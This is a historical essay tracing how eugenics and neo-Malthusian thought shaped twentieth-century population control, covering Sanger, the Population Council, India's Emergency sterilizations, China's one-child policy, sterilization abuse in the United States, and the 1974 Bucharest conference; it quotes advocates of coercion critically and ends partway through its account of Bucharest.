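# How population control was reframed as reproductive health after eugenics and coercion

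## Eugenics, birth control and the origins of population control

Population control is the organized effort to change the size or make-up of a population. For much of the later twentieth century, the phrase meant an American-led and largely American-funded campaign to lower birth rates in Asia, Latin America and Africa. Most of the governments that joined offered contraception and urged people to use it. A few, including India and China, pressured or forced people into sterilization. In September 1994, at a United Nations conference in Cairo, 179 governments made women's reproductive health and rights the new purpose of population policy, and few people in the field would now call themselves population controllers.

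Critics and defenders of population programmes still dispute how much changed in 1994 besides the language, and they disagree partly about where the programmes came from. Critics often trace them to eugenics, while defenders answer that this rewrites the history of a humanitarian cause. Both sides can point to real people and documents, and they often use the same words to mean different things.

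### What the terms mean

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's inherited qualities by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging or preventing others from doing so. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Rutherford (2021), in *A cautionary history of eugenics*, describes a movement that wanted more children from people it deemed "desirable" and fewer from the "undesirable" or "defective". It pursued the second aim mainly through enforced sterilization.

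Eugenicists care about who has children, while neo-Malthusians care about how many are born. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outrun the food supply. Neo-Malthusians hold that rapid population growth is a major cause of poverty or environmental damage and that lower birth rates would help. Margaret Sanger's American campaign gave contraception the name "birth control" in 1914. Feminist supporters of birth control wanted each woman to decide for herself whether and when to have a child, an aim that is met whatever she decides.

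"Population control" is the loosest of these terms. Hodgson and Watkins (1997), in *Feminists and neo-Malthusians*, apply it to any movement that sets out to change a population in the aggregate, including movements for more births. They add that the word "control" came to imply coercion only later, and they credit feminists with the change. Connelly (2006), in *Seeing beyond the State*, uses the term even more broadly, to include the campaigns against Asian immigration in the late nineteenth century. In Connelly's view, all these movements treated human beings as populations that politics and science could shape. The definition matters to the argument about ancestry because, if eugenics is already one kind of population control, we should expect the two to look alike.

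The aims can conflict. At the start of the twentieth century, many eugenicists opposed legal contraception because they expected prudent, educated couples to use it and the poor to ignore it. President Theodore Roosevelt complained in 1907 of the "race suicide" of well-to-do women who avoided marriage or had small families. But the doctrines were also easy to combine. In *Race Improvement*, a letter to a British medical journal, Dunlop (1914) recommended small families on neo-Malthusian lines as the way to improve the race, and called it "dysgenic, as well as cruel" (dysgenic meaning harmful to the hereditary stock) to keep parents ignorant of how to limit their families.

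### Sanger's search for allies

Margaret Sanger began on the far left, as a socialist and a member of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. Her early views owed much to the anarchist Emma Goldman, who urged workers to have fewer children and so deprive factories and armies of recruits. In 1914 Sanger founded a paper, *The Woman Rebel*, to bring knowledge of contraception to the masses. Some of its articles defended assassination and denounced marriage. The Comstock laws censored literature that the authorities thought obscene, including this sort of writing, and Sanger fled the country in 1914 to escape prosecution.

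Sanger came back arguing instead that birth control would reduce poverty and the number of "defective" children. Hodgson and Watkins believe she changed her argument at least partly because she saw that she needed new allies to get contraception legalized. The leaders of the campaign for women's votes were the natural allies, but they turned her away. In 1915 she asked 50 prominent women to state publicly that they believed in and practised birth control. The answer was to "wait until we get the vote". The suffrage leader Carrie Chapman Catt later declined to sponsor Sanger's American Birth Control League, calling the reform too narrow "and too sordid".

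Suffragists were wary of Sanger's campaign because open talk of sex and contraception put their own work at risk. They had spent decades persuading male legislators that women voters would strengthen traditional morals, and they already had to answer the charge of race suicide. Sanger tried to meet the objection by breaking with the Left in 1917, the year of the Bolshevik Revolution, and by arguing that only medical professionals should distribute contraceptives, which turned a sexual question into a medical one. But even after women won the vote in 1920, the National Woman's Party and the League of Women Voters would not support her.

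Margaret Sanger sought support from the neo-Malthusians, who were few, and from the eugenicists, who had prestige. She recruited Lothrop Stoddard to the board of her league. His 1920 book *The Rising Tide of Color Against White World-Supremacy* claimed that the faster growth of other races would soon overwhelm the white race. Her magazine published neo-Malthusian articles by the sociologist Edward Alsworth Ross. She promised poor women that a small family would bring them better health and more comfort, and promised the elite that contraception would improve the race if it reached the "less fit". In 1919 she wrote that "Eugenics without Birth Control" was "a house built upon the sands."

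Eugenicists were also changing their minds about birth control. By the 1920s the middle classes used contraception so widely that, from a eugenic point of view, legalizing it could do little further harm and might do good if the poor took it up. The biologist Raymond Pearl thought it was pointless to keep lecturing the "fitter classes" on their duty to breed, or to target only the most obviously unfit. He thought real eugenics meant narrowing the gap in birth rates between rich and poor across the world, and Connelly traces his unlikely alliance with Sanger to this view. In 1933 the American Eugenics Society formally endorsed Sanger's campaign.

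Some of this was tactical, but Sanger stayed with the eugenicists through the 1930s, when their association with Nazi Germany had made them a liability. Hodgson and Watkins take that as a sign of conviction. In 1926 she proposed "a bonus or a yearly pension" for "obviously unfit parents" who agreed to sterilization. In 1950, by Connelly's account, she was still calling for the sterilization of people with "dysgenic qualities of body and mind". She did disagree with the eugenicists on some points, and never accepted that a state had the right to force women to bear children. In 2020, Planned Parenthood of Greater New York took her name off its Manhattan clinic because of her record on eugenics.

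### Sterilization by law

Sanger's clinics had to persuade women to come, but American eugenicists had meanwhile secured laws for compulsory sterilization. From 1907, state legislatures allowed doctors to sterilize people, mostly inmates of institutions, whom officials judged unfit to have children. In 1927, the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell*, allowing the state to sterilize a young woman named Carrie Buck. Time's *Eugenics for Democracy*, a report from the period, counted 29 states with such laws. The states sterilized "upwards of 60,000" people, according to the Hudson Institute's *Carnegie's Midnight Confession*, a commentary on foundations that had paid for eugenic research.

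Britain never passed such a law. Parliament defeated a sterilization bill in 1931, and the Eugenics Society in London then turned towards population research (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026, *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*). The Society's secretary, the doctor C. P. Blacker, had worked hard to promote sterilization. The article *Defective data* describes the case of a man known as H, who wanted the operation. A surgeon at Guy's Hospital refused because it might be illegal. Blacker found another surgeon in Leicester, and members of the Society's council paid for the operation themselves. It took place in February 1931, and Blacker then reported the "very satisfactory results" in the Society's journal. A single operation could have little eugenic effect, but it was good publicity for sterilization.

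### The people and the money after 1945

The war changed what eugenicists could say in public, but Frederick Osborn, a wealthy American who had taught himself population science, had already begun to adapt. He had served on the committee that published the papers of the 1932 international eugenics congress, *A Decade of Progress in Eugenics* (1934), with Madison Grant, who preached Nordic superiority, and Harry Laughlin, who had drafted a model sterilization law. But as a leader of the American Eugenics Society, Osborn rejected the claim that some classes or races were genetically superior. Time reported that he wanted the "feebleminded" sterilized but opposed compulsion for anyone else.

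Ramsden (2006), in *Confronting the Stigma of Perfection*, calls this "reform eugenics" and explains how Osborn expected it to work. Surveys suggested that less successful people wanted contraception. If welfare programmes supplied it, those people would choose to have fewer children, and the hereditary quality of the population would rise without anyone having to mention heredity. The plan depended on an assumption Osborn kept from the older eugenics, that social success is a rough guide to genetic worth.

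Osborn was also a trustee of the Milbank Memorial Fund, which was the main patron of American demography (the statistical study of populations) from 1928. It sponsored the field's professional association, first journal and first graduate programme, Princeton's Office of Population Research. According to *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World* (2021), the Fund's purpose was partly eugenic: to increase birth control among the poor and family size in the white middle class. In 1944 the Rockefeller Foundation replaced Milbank as the Princeton office's largest patron.

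The Rockefellers had been giving quietly for longer. John D. Rockefeller Jr. authorized an anonymous gift to Sanger's league in 1924, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the family's papers. His son, John D. Rockefeller 3rd, was more open and pressed the family's foundation to act on population growth. The Foundation preferred agriculture, which caused less trouble, so in June 1952 he called his own conference at Williamsburg, Virginia, under the auspices of the National Academy of Sciences. In November he incorporated the Population Council and gave $100,000 to start it. He became its president and Osborn its vice-president; Osborn was then president from 1957 to 1959. The Ford Foundation gave the Council $94 million over its first 23 years, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' association that is critical of this kind of giving.

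Sanger had come out of retirement in 1946, and in 1952 she and her colleagues founded the International Planned Parenthood Federation in Bombay. It linked national family planning associations, and Blacker became its administrative chairman. Most of the new foundation money went to the demographers instead. The sociologist J. Mayone Stycos remarked in 1968 that small groups of courageous women had argued for birth control for decades and had received as little attention as such women usually did. Then, he said, some "less vociferous but more influential men of affairs" began to worry about starvation, war and communism.

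The two groups learned to work together, and their boards overlapped. When the demographer Frank Lorimer objected in 1956 to paying for propaganda organizations, Osborn asked whether he wished Margaret Sanger had never been born.

### How deep the tie went

*American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World* makes the case for direct descent: the Population Council took Milbank's eugenic project and widened it to the whole world. The historian Linda Gordon draws a different line. She gives population control "distinctly separate roots" from American birth control, and describes Planned Parenthood as the marriage in which the feminist partner became subordinate. Hodgson and Watkins doubt that Sanger would have recognized the description, since she had preached neo-Malthusianism for most of her life. (Gordon's argument clears birth control, in any case. It does nothing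 to clear population control.)

By contrast, Jane O'Sullivan, an advocate of slower population growth, argued in a 2022 essay that the pioneers wanted to free women from unwanted pregnancies, and that the international movement of the 1960s was a humanitarian response to real threats to food and development. She says that most countries used only voluntary measures, that coercion came from national governments and their quotas, and that family planning professionals opposed it well before Cairo.

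These people are partly addressing different questions: whether the same individuals took part, whether they kept the same ideas, and whether they did the same things. The evidence differs for each question.

The continuity in personnel is hardly in dispute. Osborn, Blacker and Sanger all held high office in the new organizations, and none of them had given up eugenics. Under Osborn's presidency, the Population Council made regular grants to the American Eugenics Society. Blacker called his approach "crypto-eugenics" in a 1956 letter cited by Connelly. *Burying Galton to Save Eugenics* (2020), a hostile blog post that draws on the journal of Britain's Eugenics Society, quotes him advising the Society to pursue its ends "by less obvious means". This shows what Blacker hoped family planning would achieve, but not that his colleagues hoped for the same. Some of them had come to family planning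 for quite different reasons.

Frank Notestein, the Princeton demographer who helped Rockefeller found the Council, is the best example. In the early 1940s he did not regard population growth in itself as a problem. He and his colleague Kingsley Davis blamed colonial rule, which had lowered death rates in poor countries while holding back the industry that would in time have lowered birth rates. They recommended decolonization and development aid. Once the Rockefeller Foundation was funding his work, Notestein argued that population growth itself was the obstacle. *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World* suggests that he was probably responding to sceptics around the Foundation. This is an inference, though the timing fits. If it is right, Notestein moved towards population control under the influence of patrons worried about American power and business, and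 concern about heredity had little to do with it.

The population control movement took over only some of the ideas of eugenics. Some of what its founders said in private was plainly eugenic. At the 1952 conference, Connelly reports, the participants worried about the "quality" of Western societies as well as their power relative to everyone else. Julian Huxley, the first head of the UN's educational and scientific agency, had called in 1948 for a world population policy, by "persuasion or by compulsion", after citing research that the less intelligent were having more children. But the movement's main argument was economic. Its central text was a 1958 study of India by the economists Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover, who calculated that income per head would be 40 percent higher after thirty years if the birth rate fell by half. They got this result by assuming that smaller families save more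 and that the savings become investment. Many economists later thought the model weak, but it contained no claim about inherited worth.

Ramsden's account of the population organizations supports the same conclusion. Demographers wanted to shed the stigma of eugenics, and Davis stated in a 1945 volume that the book contained nothing on population "quality". Osborn accepted that population size came first, and in return he obtained limited funds for fellowships, conferences and training in medical genetics. On this evidence, eugenics survived at the Population Council as a small, tolerated programme beside a much larger one.

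The belief that experts should manage the fertility of the poor did carry over, and it came only partly from the United States. Indian nationalists had taken up family planning before independence, and after 1947 middle-class Indians who had once wanted contraceptives for themselves began promoting them among the poor. In several countries, local elites saw family planning as a way to contain the growth of poor, rural or indigenous groups.

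In practice the break with eugenics was sharper, at least until the early 1960s. The American laws had let officials sterilize people without their consent. The Population Council paid for students, surveys and contraceptive research, and the Federation's affiliates ran clinics that women were free to avoid. O'Sullivan has good grounds for calling this early work voluntary, though what the organizers were willing to accept qualifies that description. At a Council conference on the intrauterine device, a contraceptive that a health worker has to insert and remove, one participant saw an advantage: "once the damn thing is in the patient cannot change her mind."

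O'Sullivan also writes that she knows of no instance in which the family planning organizations advocated coercion, but statements Connelly found in their archives complicate that claim. In 1956 Blacker thought that some governments might need "compulsory measures" to control their populations. Osborn expected some countries to rely on abortion and sterilization, and told colleagues, "We must be prepared to accept very different approaches from our own." Both men held that every country should decide for itself, and neither was proposing to force anyone. In other settings the same movement described family planning as a human right. While the programmes were still small, nobody had to choose between that right and each country's freedom to decide.

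## How population programmes turned coercive

India made family planning part of its first five-year plan in 1952, and participation was voluntary at first. The government opened clinics and waited for people to come. When few did, it sent workers and volunteers out to explain contraception. In June 1960 one volunteer, S. K. Khan, called at ten houses in the village of Mahomedpur. She could not hold a meeting because of a rumour that family planners gave injections to sterilise women. Mytheli Sreenivas's history, *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India*, describes many such visits. Some women asked for other kinds of help and some stayed away, and the volunteers had no power to make them take part.

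Sixteen years later, Indian police were surrounding villages and taking men to be sterilized. By then, family planning had far more money, and officials were measuring success in a new way.

Much of the early money was American. In 1966 the Ford Foundation alone spent $26.3 million on population work, about as much as the family planning budgets of India, Pakistan, South Korea, Taiwan and four other countries combined. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) provided well over half of all international population aid between 1967 and 1973. According to Connelly, local doctors and civic leaders usually began by founding a family planning association. The Population Council then obtained an invitation for an advisory mission, which proposed a national programme and promised foreign aid to pay for it. In Bangladesh, Thailand, Tunisia and several other countries, donors came to supply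 two-thirds or more of the family planning budget.

### From a birth rate to a quota

A government that promises a lower birth rate cannot easily measure its progress from month to month, but it can count operations and intrauterine devices (IUDs). From the mid-1960s, India's central government gave each state an acceptor target. Acceptor targets were quotas of people whom a state, district or health worker had to get to use contraception or be sterilized.

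A hypothetical district of one million people shows how such a quota works. India's goal in the 1960s was to cut the birth rate from 40 to 25 births a year per thousand people, which in this district means 15,000 fewer births a year. If couples who accept sterilization would otherwise have had a child every five years, each operation prevents a fifth of a birth a year, so meeting the goal requires 75,000 sterilized couples. Over ten years, that is 7,500 operations a year. With 150 health workers, each must bring in 50 people a year, or about one a week.

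Suppose a worker has a target of 50 sterilizations, but only 30 people in her area want the operation. Her supervisor, who has a district total to report, stops her pay until she finds the other 20. She is unlikely to persuade the landlord or the headmaster. A labourer in debt is easier to persuade, because the government's incentive payment for sterilization may be worth weeks of wages to him. If he still refuses, she can hint that he may have trouble with his ration card. Putting pressure on the poor is her easiest way to get paid, even though the national plan doesn't instruct her to do it.

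The quota can also fail to reduce births, because it counts a man of sixty whose wife is past childbearing the same as a father of thirty. Sterilizing the older man prevents no births, but a worker who is short of her quota in March still has an incentive to bring him in.

### The case for going beyond family planning

While governments were building these programmes, some American academics argued that voluntary family planning could never control population growth. Kingsley Davis, the demographer who had blamed colonial rule for rapid population growth in the 1940s, made the best version of the argument in *Population Policy* (1967). He pointed out that contraception lets couples have the number of children they want, which may be far more than a country can support. In one Tunisian survey, 68 percent of married couples were willing to use birth control, but the average number of children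 they thought ideal was 4.3. Advocates often called family planning a first step. Davis replied that nobody had said what the second step was, and that the first was becoming an excuse for not taking it.

Davis wanted governments to change people's reasons for having children. His suggestions included paying people to be sterilized, taxing children, charging a substantial fee for marriage licences and ending tax breaks for parents. He also wanted equal pay and education for women, so that they would have other things to do with their lives. Some of his ideas were compulsory. He suggested that a state could require abortion for "illegitimate" pregnancies or make women work outside the home. Yet he also wrote that direct compulsion, such as forced sterilization, was unnecessary, and that the real task was to find attractive alternatives to family life.

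Davis was right that millions of private decisions need not add up to the birth rate a government wants, but he was too pessimistic about how fast those decisions could change. *Getting family planning and population back on track* (Potts, 2014) gives the example of Thailand, where average family size fell from about six children to 3.5 between 1969 and 1977, once modern contraception was available. The same fall took 58 years in the nineteenth-century United States.

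In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, a forecast that later damaged his reputation. He wanted population control in the United States through incentives and penalties, but "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". When an Indian minister proposed sterilizing every man with three or more children, Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause". He presented the famine as certain, and his argument depended on that, because almost any measure might look mild compared with imminent starvation on that scale.

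In his 1969 article "Beyond Family Planning", Bernard Berelson, the president of the Population Council, reviewed 29 proposals for population control. He judged whether each was technically ready, politically possible, practical to administer, affordable, ethical and likely to work. Voluntary programmes did fairly well, largely because the bolder schemes were unworkable or no government would accept them. Berelson doubted that coercion was ethical or effective, but he also saw a "natural history" in family planning, a progression "from softer to harder methods". Connelly reports that Berelson called for research on "a mass involuntary method". A Ford Foundation report of about 1967 had already described the idea of aeroplanes spraying "a contraceptive aerial mist" over places like India.

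Berelson asked colleagues for ideas about American policy, and Frederick Jaffe of Planned Parenthood answered with a memorandum, *Activities Relevant to the Study of Population Policy for the United States* (1969). Its table of drastic measures listed other people's proposals, including Davis's, but opponents have often circulated the table as Planned Parenthood's own programme.

Some people inside the movement objected. Malcolm Potts, a family planning doctor, told a London audience in 1969 that talk of moving beyond family planning was "dangerous and unnecessary". He thought governments were considering compulsion because they had never properly tried offering people a free choice of methods.

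### India's Emergency

India's experience with the IUD gives Potts some support. Health workers introduced it in 1965 and uptake was fast, but many women suffered side effects and the public soon turned against it. Officials concluded they needed a permanent method. In 1971 they began to hold sterilization camps, temporary field hospitals that operated only on men, because a vasectomy is quicker and safer than the equivalent operation on a woman. By then India had targets, payments to people who accepted contraception and fees for the "motivators" who brought them in. Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package* adds that coercion began before the Emergency.

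On 25 June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency. A court had just found her guilty of electoral malpractice, and she risked losing office. Her government jailed opponents, censored the press and banned strikes and public meetings. Her younger son Sanjay, who held no government post, made family planning part of a five-point programme of his own and pressed state chief ministers for results.

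India's National Population Policy of April 1976 raised the payments for sterilization, made some central aid to the states depend on their family planning results, and permitted state legislatures to make sterilization compulsory. The health minister, Karan Singh, had told a United Nations conference in Bucharest in 1974 that development was the best contraceptive. He now said that the country could not simply wait for education and economic development to bring the birth rate down.

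Potts thinks these two statements are linked, because leaders who believe both that only development lowers birth rates and that population growth is blocking development will see force as the only way out. He believes that Indira Gandhi would not have needed coercion if she had known what good voluntary services could do. This may explain Singh's reasoning, but it explains less about Sanjay Gandhi or a state that paid its staff by the number of operations.

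No compulsory sterilization law ever took effect in India. Maharashtra passed a bill covering couples with three or more children, but the central government sent it back for revision. Officials used force anyway, mainly through quotas. Every government department received a sterilization target, including those unrelated to health, and some states gave targets to teachers, tax collectors and police officers. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) describes weekly targets, with suspension of pay or dismissal for those who fell short. In June 1976, Uttar Pradesh withheld the salaries of more than 24,000 health and family planning employees who had not met their quarterly quota.

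Employees were also under pressure to be sterilized themselves, since their benefits or jobs could depend on having a certificate. According to Sur (2021), in *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?*, officials in some places also demanded certificates from other citizens before providing housing, irrigation water, a ration card or treatment at a public clinic.

In parts of northern India, police rounded up men for sterilization. Early on 6 November 1976, the village of Uttawar, in Haryana, woke to an order over loudspeakers for all males over 15 to assemble on the main road. Police had surrounded the village, and they searched the houses for anyone in hiding. By the villagers' account, the police picked out about 400 men and took them to nearby towns. They accused many of them of possessing illegal weapons or being likely to cause violence, and then took them to clinics to be sterilized.

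The government recorded about 2.7 million sterilizations in the year to March 1976, 8.3 million the next year and fewer than one million the year after. The figure of eight million often given for the whole Emergency covers only its second financial year. About three-quarters of the operations that year were vasectomies. The states carried out almost twice the central target of 4.3 million cited in The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine at Lancaster University. The magazine also describes letters in which the central government congratulated states that had exceeded their targets and urged them to continue.

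These totals do not measure how many people were forced, since they include people who wanted the operation or the money. But the Shah Commission, which the next government set up to investigate the Emergency, registered 1,778 complaints of deaths linked to sterilization and 548 reports of operations on unmarried people. The rules excluded unmarried people, anyone over 55 and anyone with fewer than two children, but a worker with a quota to fill might bring them in anyway.

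Foreign donors had helped build the programme that ran the camps, though they did not run the camps themselves. Seventeen Ford Foundation consultants had worked in the programme on long contracts. President Lyndon Johnson had vowed in the 1960s not to "piss away foreign aid" on countries that ignored their population problems. Connelly concludes that the population movement gave comparatively weak states extraordinary new means to watch and control their citizens, and regards the Emergency as the most dramatic example. When World Bank president Robert McNamara visited India in November 1976, near the height of the campaign, he praised the government's determination.

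In January 1977 Indira Gandhi unexpectedly called an election, and the sterilization drive stopped. Her Congress party lost power in March, for the first time since independence. In *The Issue that Inflamed India*, a report for Time magazine, Malkin judged that sterilization had cost her the election "above everything else". Voters had many other reasons to be angry, including the mass arrests. But Pelras and Renk found that the states with the most intense coercion were more likely to vote out the incumbent party, which is consistent with Malkin's judgment.

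The new government renamed the Department of Family Planning the Department of Family Welfare. The programme shifted its focus from men to women but kept its targets until 1996. In *India's Population Policy*, the World Bank economist Gulhati described the coercion during the Emergency as a "brief flirtation with coercive family planning". Sreenivas sees it as the culmination of the way India had regulated reproduction since independence. Sreenivas has the better case on the methods, since the targets, payments and camps were all in use before the Emergency began in June 1975. The Emergency removed the checks from newspapers, courts and elections that might have made officials stop.

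### What the campaign did to trust

The ministry that ran the sterilization drive launched India's national immunization programme in 1978. The same health workers who had pressed parents to be sterilized now asked them to bring in their children to be vaccinated. Two groups of economists have tried to measure whether the sterilization drive made people distrust the immunization programme.

Pelras and Renk compared children born after the Emergency with their older siblings and with older children in the same village. This controls for whatever is constant about a family or village, such as its wealth or general attitude to medicine. The vaccination gap between older and younger children was worse in states with more "excessive" sterilizations, meaning those above a level that the central government had defined as achievable. If half of a state's sterilizations were excessive, compared with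 none, the younger children were 17 percent less likely to have had any vaccine and 34 percent less likely to have had the triple vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Pelras and Renk estimate that about six million fewer children received the triple vaccine as a result.

Pelras and Renk found more evidence that the pattern in high-coercion states came from a loss of trust than from a worse supply of vaccines. The effect was stronger near rural hospitals, where people were more likely to have seen the coercion. Better-educated parents in those states, who probably followed the news more closely, were less likely to vaccinate their children than similar parents elsewhere.

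Sur looked for the effect forty years later, in a national survey from 2015–16. A simple comparison between states would mislead if officials had pushed hardest where people already distrusted doctors. Sanjay Gandhi's influence was greatest near the capital, so Sur used each state's distance from Delhi to isolate the part of the sterilization drive that came from political pressure. Compared with no rise in sterilizations, an average rise lowered the completion of childhood vaccines by 8.1 percentage points, when the average completion rate was 32.1 percent. *Understanding Vaccine Hesitancy* (Sur, 2022) also found the effect in surveys going back to 1992–93, and a 2023 revision added a comparison of places on either side of geographic boundaries.

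The long-run estimate is harder to trust. It requires that distance from Delhi affect vaccination today only through the sterilization campaign, but northern India differs from the south in many other ways, including schooling and the quality of local government. Sur showed that distance did not predict increases in sterilization before 1976. This supports attributing the later increases to the campaign, but distance could still be linked to vaccination for other reasons. The comparison between siblings avoids most of this problem and gives good reason to think that the Emergency put parents off vaccines for at least some years.

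### China's one-child policy

China's coercion went further and lasted much longer. In the 1970s its government ran a campaign under the slogan "later, longer, fewer", which meant later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. Fertility fell from almost six children per woman in 1970 to below three by the end of the decade. The leadership wanted a faster fall, and in September 1980 it published an open letter asking Communist Party members to have only one child. Local governments turned the request into rules enforced through birth permits, fines and dismissal from state jobs.

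Connelly says that the international movement influenced China's one-child policy but that China developed it quite independently. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has traced one connection through Song Jian, a missile scientist who came across European computer models of population on a trip abroad in 1978. He used similar methods to produce alarming projections for China, which helped persuade its leaders that one child per couple was the only solution.

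The worst year in China was 1983, when the family planning minister, Qian Xinzhong, ordered IUDs for women with one child, sterilization for one partner in couples with two, and abortion for unauthorized pregnancies. Officials recorded more than 20 million sterilizations that year, about four in five of them on women. The total was over twice that of India at the height of the Emergency. In the same year, the United Nations gave its first Population Award jointly to Qian and Indira Gandhi.

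Rural resentment forced the government into a partial retreat. From 1984 it allowed more exceptions, and many provinces let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. But the government also made local officials answerable for births. Under a rule that spread around 1990, an official who missed the birth target could lose a promotion or bonus even if he had done everything else well. This put a whole bureaucracy under the same pressure as the Indian health worker, and reports of forced abortions continued into the 2010s.

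China was one of the governments that adopted the Cairo conference's programme in 1994, which included a promise that couples could decide freely how many children to have. It kept its one-child policy for two more decades. In October 2015, when its main worry was an ageing population, the government announced that it would end the policy. From January 2016 it allowed all couples two children, but the state still set the limit.

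### Sterilization abuse in the United States and Puerto Rico

The United States had no national birth-rate target, and pressure on patients took a different form there. Around 1970 the federal government began to pay for family planning for the poor, and it soon paid for sterilization too. Many states still had eugenic sterilization laws, and some doctors and welfare officials had strong opinions about how many children poor women should have. They now cited overpopulation or the cost of welfare more often than bad heredity.

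In June 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, arranged the sterilization of two black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had signed a form with an X, believing it was for contraceptive injections. The family sued, and in 1974 a federal judge, Gerhard Gesell, found that federally funded programmes had been sterilizing an estimated 100,000 to 150,000 low-income people a year. This figure includes people who wanted the operation, but Gesell also found that officials had coerced an unknown number of people by threatening to withdraw their welfare benefits.

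In 1975, ten women of Mexican origin sued the Los Angeles county hospital. They said staff had pressed them to agree to sterilization while they were in labour, sometimes with forms in English that they could not read. The judge ruled for the doctors in 1978 and attributed the events to a breakdown in communication. Government auditors had meanwhile found 3,406 sterilizations in fiscal years 1973 to 1976 in four regions of the Indian Health Service, which treats Native Americans. Many of the consent forms did not meet federal rules. The auditors did not interview the patients, so their report does not show how many had really agreed.

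The campaigners lost in Los Angeles, but the federal government accepted their case for new rules and in 1978 issued regulations for every sterilization it paid for. The patient had to be at least 21 and mentally competent, and had to wait 30 days between signing and surgery, except in a few emergencies. Staff had to explain the operation in a language the patient understood and say that refusal would not affect any benefits. They could not take consent from a woman who was in labour or seeking an abortion. The rules addressed what had happened to the Relfs and to the women in Los Angeles, but did not cover privately funded operations.

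It is harder to judge how coercive sterilization was in Puerto Rico, an American territory. A 1937 law allowed it on eugenic grounds, and doctors and health officials encouraged it for decades. By 1965, about a third of the island's married or formerly married women aged 20 to 49 had been sterilized. Critics regard this as a campaign of population control against a colonized people, while Davis wrote in 1967 that sterilization had "proved popular" there. The island's eugenics board ordered fewer than a hundred operations, so formal compulsion was rare. Many women sought sterilization, but often when they had few other reliable methods of contraception and a doctor was recommending it just after childbirth. We cannot tell from the high rate how many would have chosen differently with better options.

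### Were most programmes voluntary?

Defenders of family planning reply that India and China were exceptions. Potts credits voluntary programmes with helping 48 percent of the world's population reach replacement fertility, the level at which each generation replaces itself. He accuses critics, including Connelly, of rewriting history to make all family planning look coercive. He points out that Reimert Ravenholt, who ran USAID's population office, opposed incentives and believed that supplying contraceptives would be enough.

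Potts is right if we count countries, since most governments with a programme never rounded anyone up or made sterilization compulsory. The fall in Thailand's birth rate shows how much a voluntary programme could do. But the exceptions include India and China, which had more than a third of the world's population around 1980 and whose two worst years account for some 29 million sterilizations. The 48 percent figure also includes China, as well as rich countries whose birth rates fell without any national programme.

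Potts answers the first difficulty by saying that most of China's fall in fertility came before the one-child policy and was "largely voluntary". He is right about the timing, but it is doubtful that the fall was largely voluntary. The sociologists Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai Yong argue that the 1970s birth-control campaign already used many of the coercive methods for which the one-child policy became notorious. Officials set limits on births, monitored women closely and pressed those with unapproved pregnancies to have abortions.

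Other programmes fell between force and free choice. South Korea had IUD quotas. Bangladesh, which Potts includes among his successes, gave money and clothing to people who accepted sterilization, and critics reported that more people came forward in the hungry months before the harvest. Nobody forced them, and some surely wanted the operation anyway. But if someone accepted the payment only because they were hungry, their acceptance is poor evidence of a free choice about having children.

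Governments were not always free to refuse either. In 1981 donors presented Kenya with a plan for a national population council whose staff would need World Bank approval. The health ministry objected, but the Bank made the council a condition of a loan for economic reform, and Kenya received the money on the day it agreed.

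## How feminists and population planners became allies

Seven years before Kenya's dispute with the World Bank, poorer countries publicly objected to this kind of pressure at a United Nations conference in Bucharest. Although many of them later ran family planning programmes, their objections and a change in US policy ten years after the conference left the population movement with few arguments and allies. By the early 1990s, some of its leaders were ready to compromise with feminists, who had been among its harshest critics.

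### Bucharest, 1974

Population control experts expected the World Population Conference of August 1974 to support their aims. In May 1973 about two dozen of them met at the Rockefeller Foundation's villa on Lake Como to discuss aid for family planning. Only two came from poorer countries, and none was a woman, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Some of them thought a world consensus was close. The US State Department wanted the conference to set goals for slower population growth in developing countries, developed countries and the world as a whole.

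Instead, delegates proposed more than 300 amendments to the draft plan. Algeria won the chair of the working group on the plan and used it to promote a "new international economic order", the poorer countries' demand for fairer trade and more aid. China blamed the world's problems on the two superpowers, and the Vatican objected to the passages on family planning. Many delegates from poorer countries argued that an unequal world economy caused poverty and that development would lower birth rates.

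Poorer countries took different sides at the conference. A press report of 30 August 1974 in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, describes Asian governments voting with the United States to keep a call for lower birth rates, which China, the Communist bloc and delegations from Latin America and Africa opposed. India's Karan Singh made the conference's most famous remark, that development is the best contraceptive, but the Americans complained that India's delegates hardly spoke.

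The conference adopted the United Nations' *World Population Plan of Action* by acclamation, and only the Vatican did not join. The plan treated population policy as the sovereign right of each nation and set no world norm for family size. It also recognized a basic right of all couples and individuals "to decide freely and responsibly the number and spacing of their ...". But it invited countries to consider numerical goals for 1985 if they thought their birth rates were too high, and it permitted incentives that did not violate human rights. The word "responsibly" also left room for interpretation, since couples were supposed to consider their duties to the community. A government could therefore accept the plan and still give its health workers acceptor targets.

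Weinberger, who headed the American delegation, thought the result was better than it looked. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare Weinberger* (1974), he told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the final text bore a "striking similarity" to the draft. He had an interest in reporting success, but he was right that the numerical goals had survived. Oscar Harkavy, who ran the Ford Foundation's population programme, was disappointed that the worldwide agreement he had expected on using family planning to reduce birth rates had "failed to materialize".

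John D. Rockefeller 3rd, the founder of the Population Council, surprised both camps by calling for a "deep and probing reappraisal" of the field and for "new and urgent attention to the role of women". Joan Dunlop, whom he had hired as his population aide the year before, had helped change his mind. She was later on the feminist side of the negotiations.

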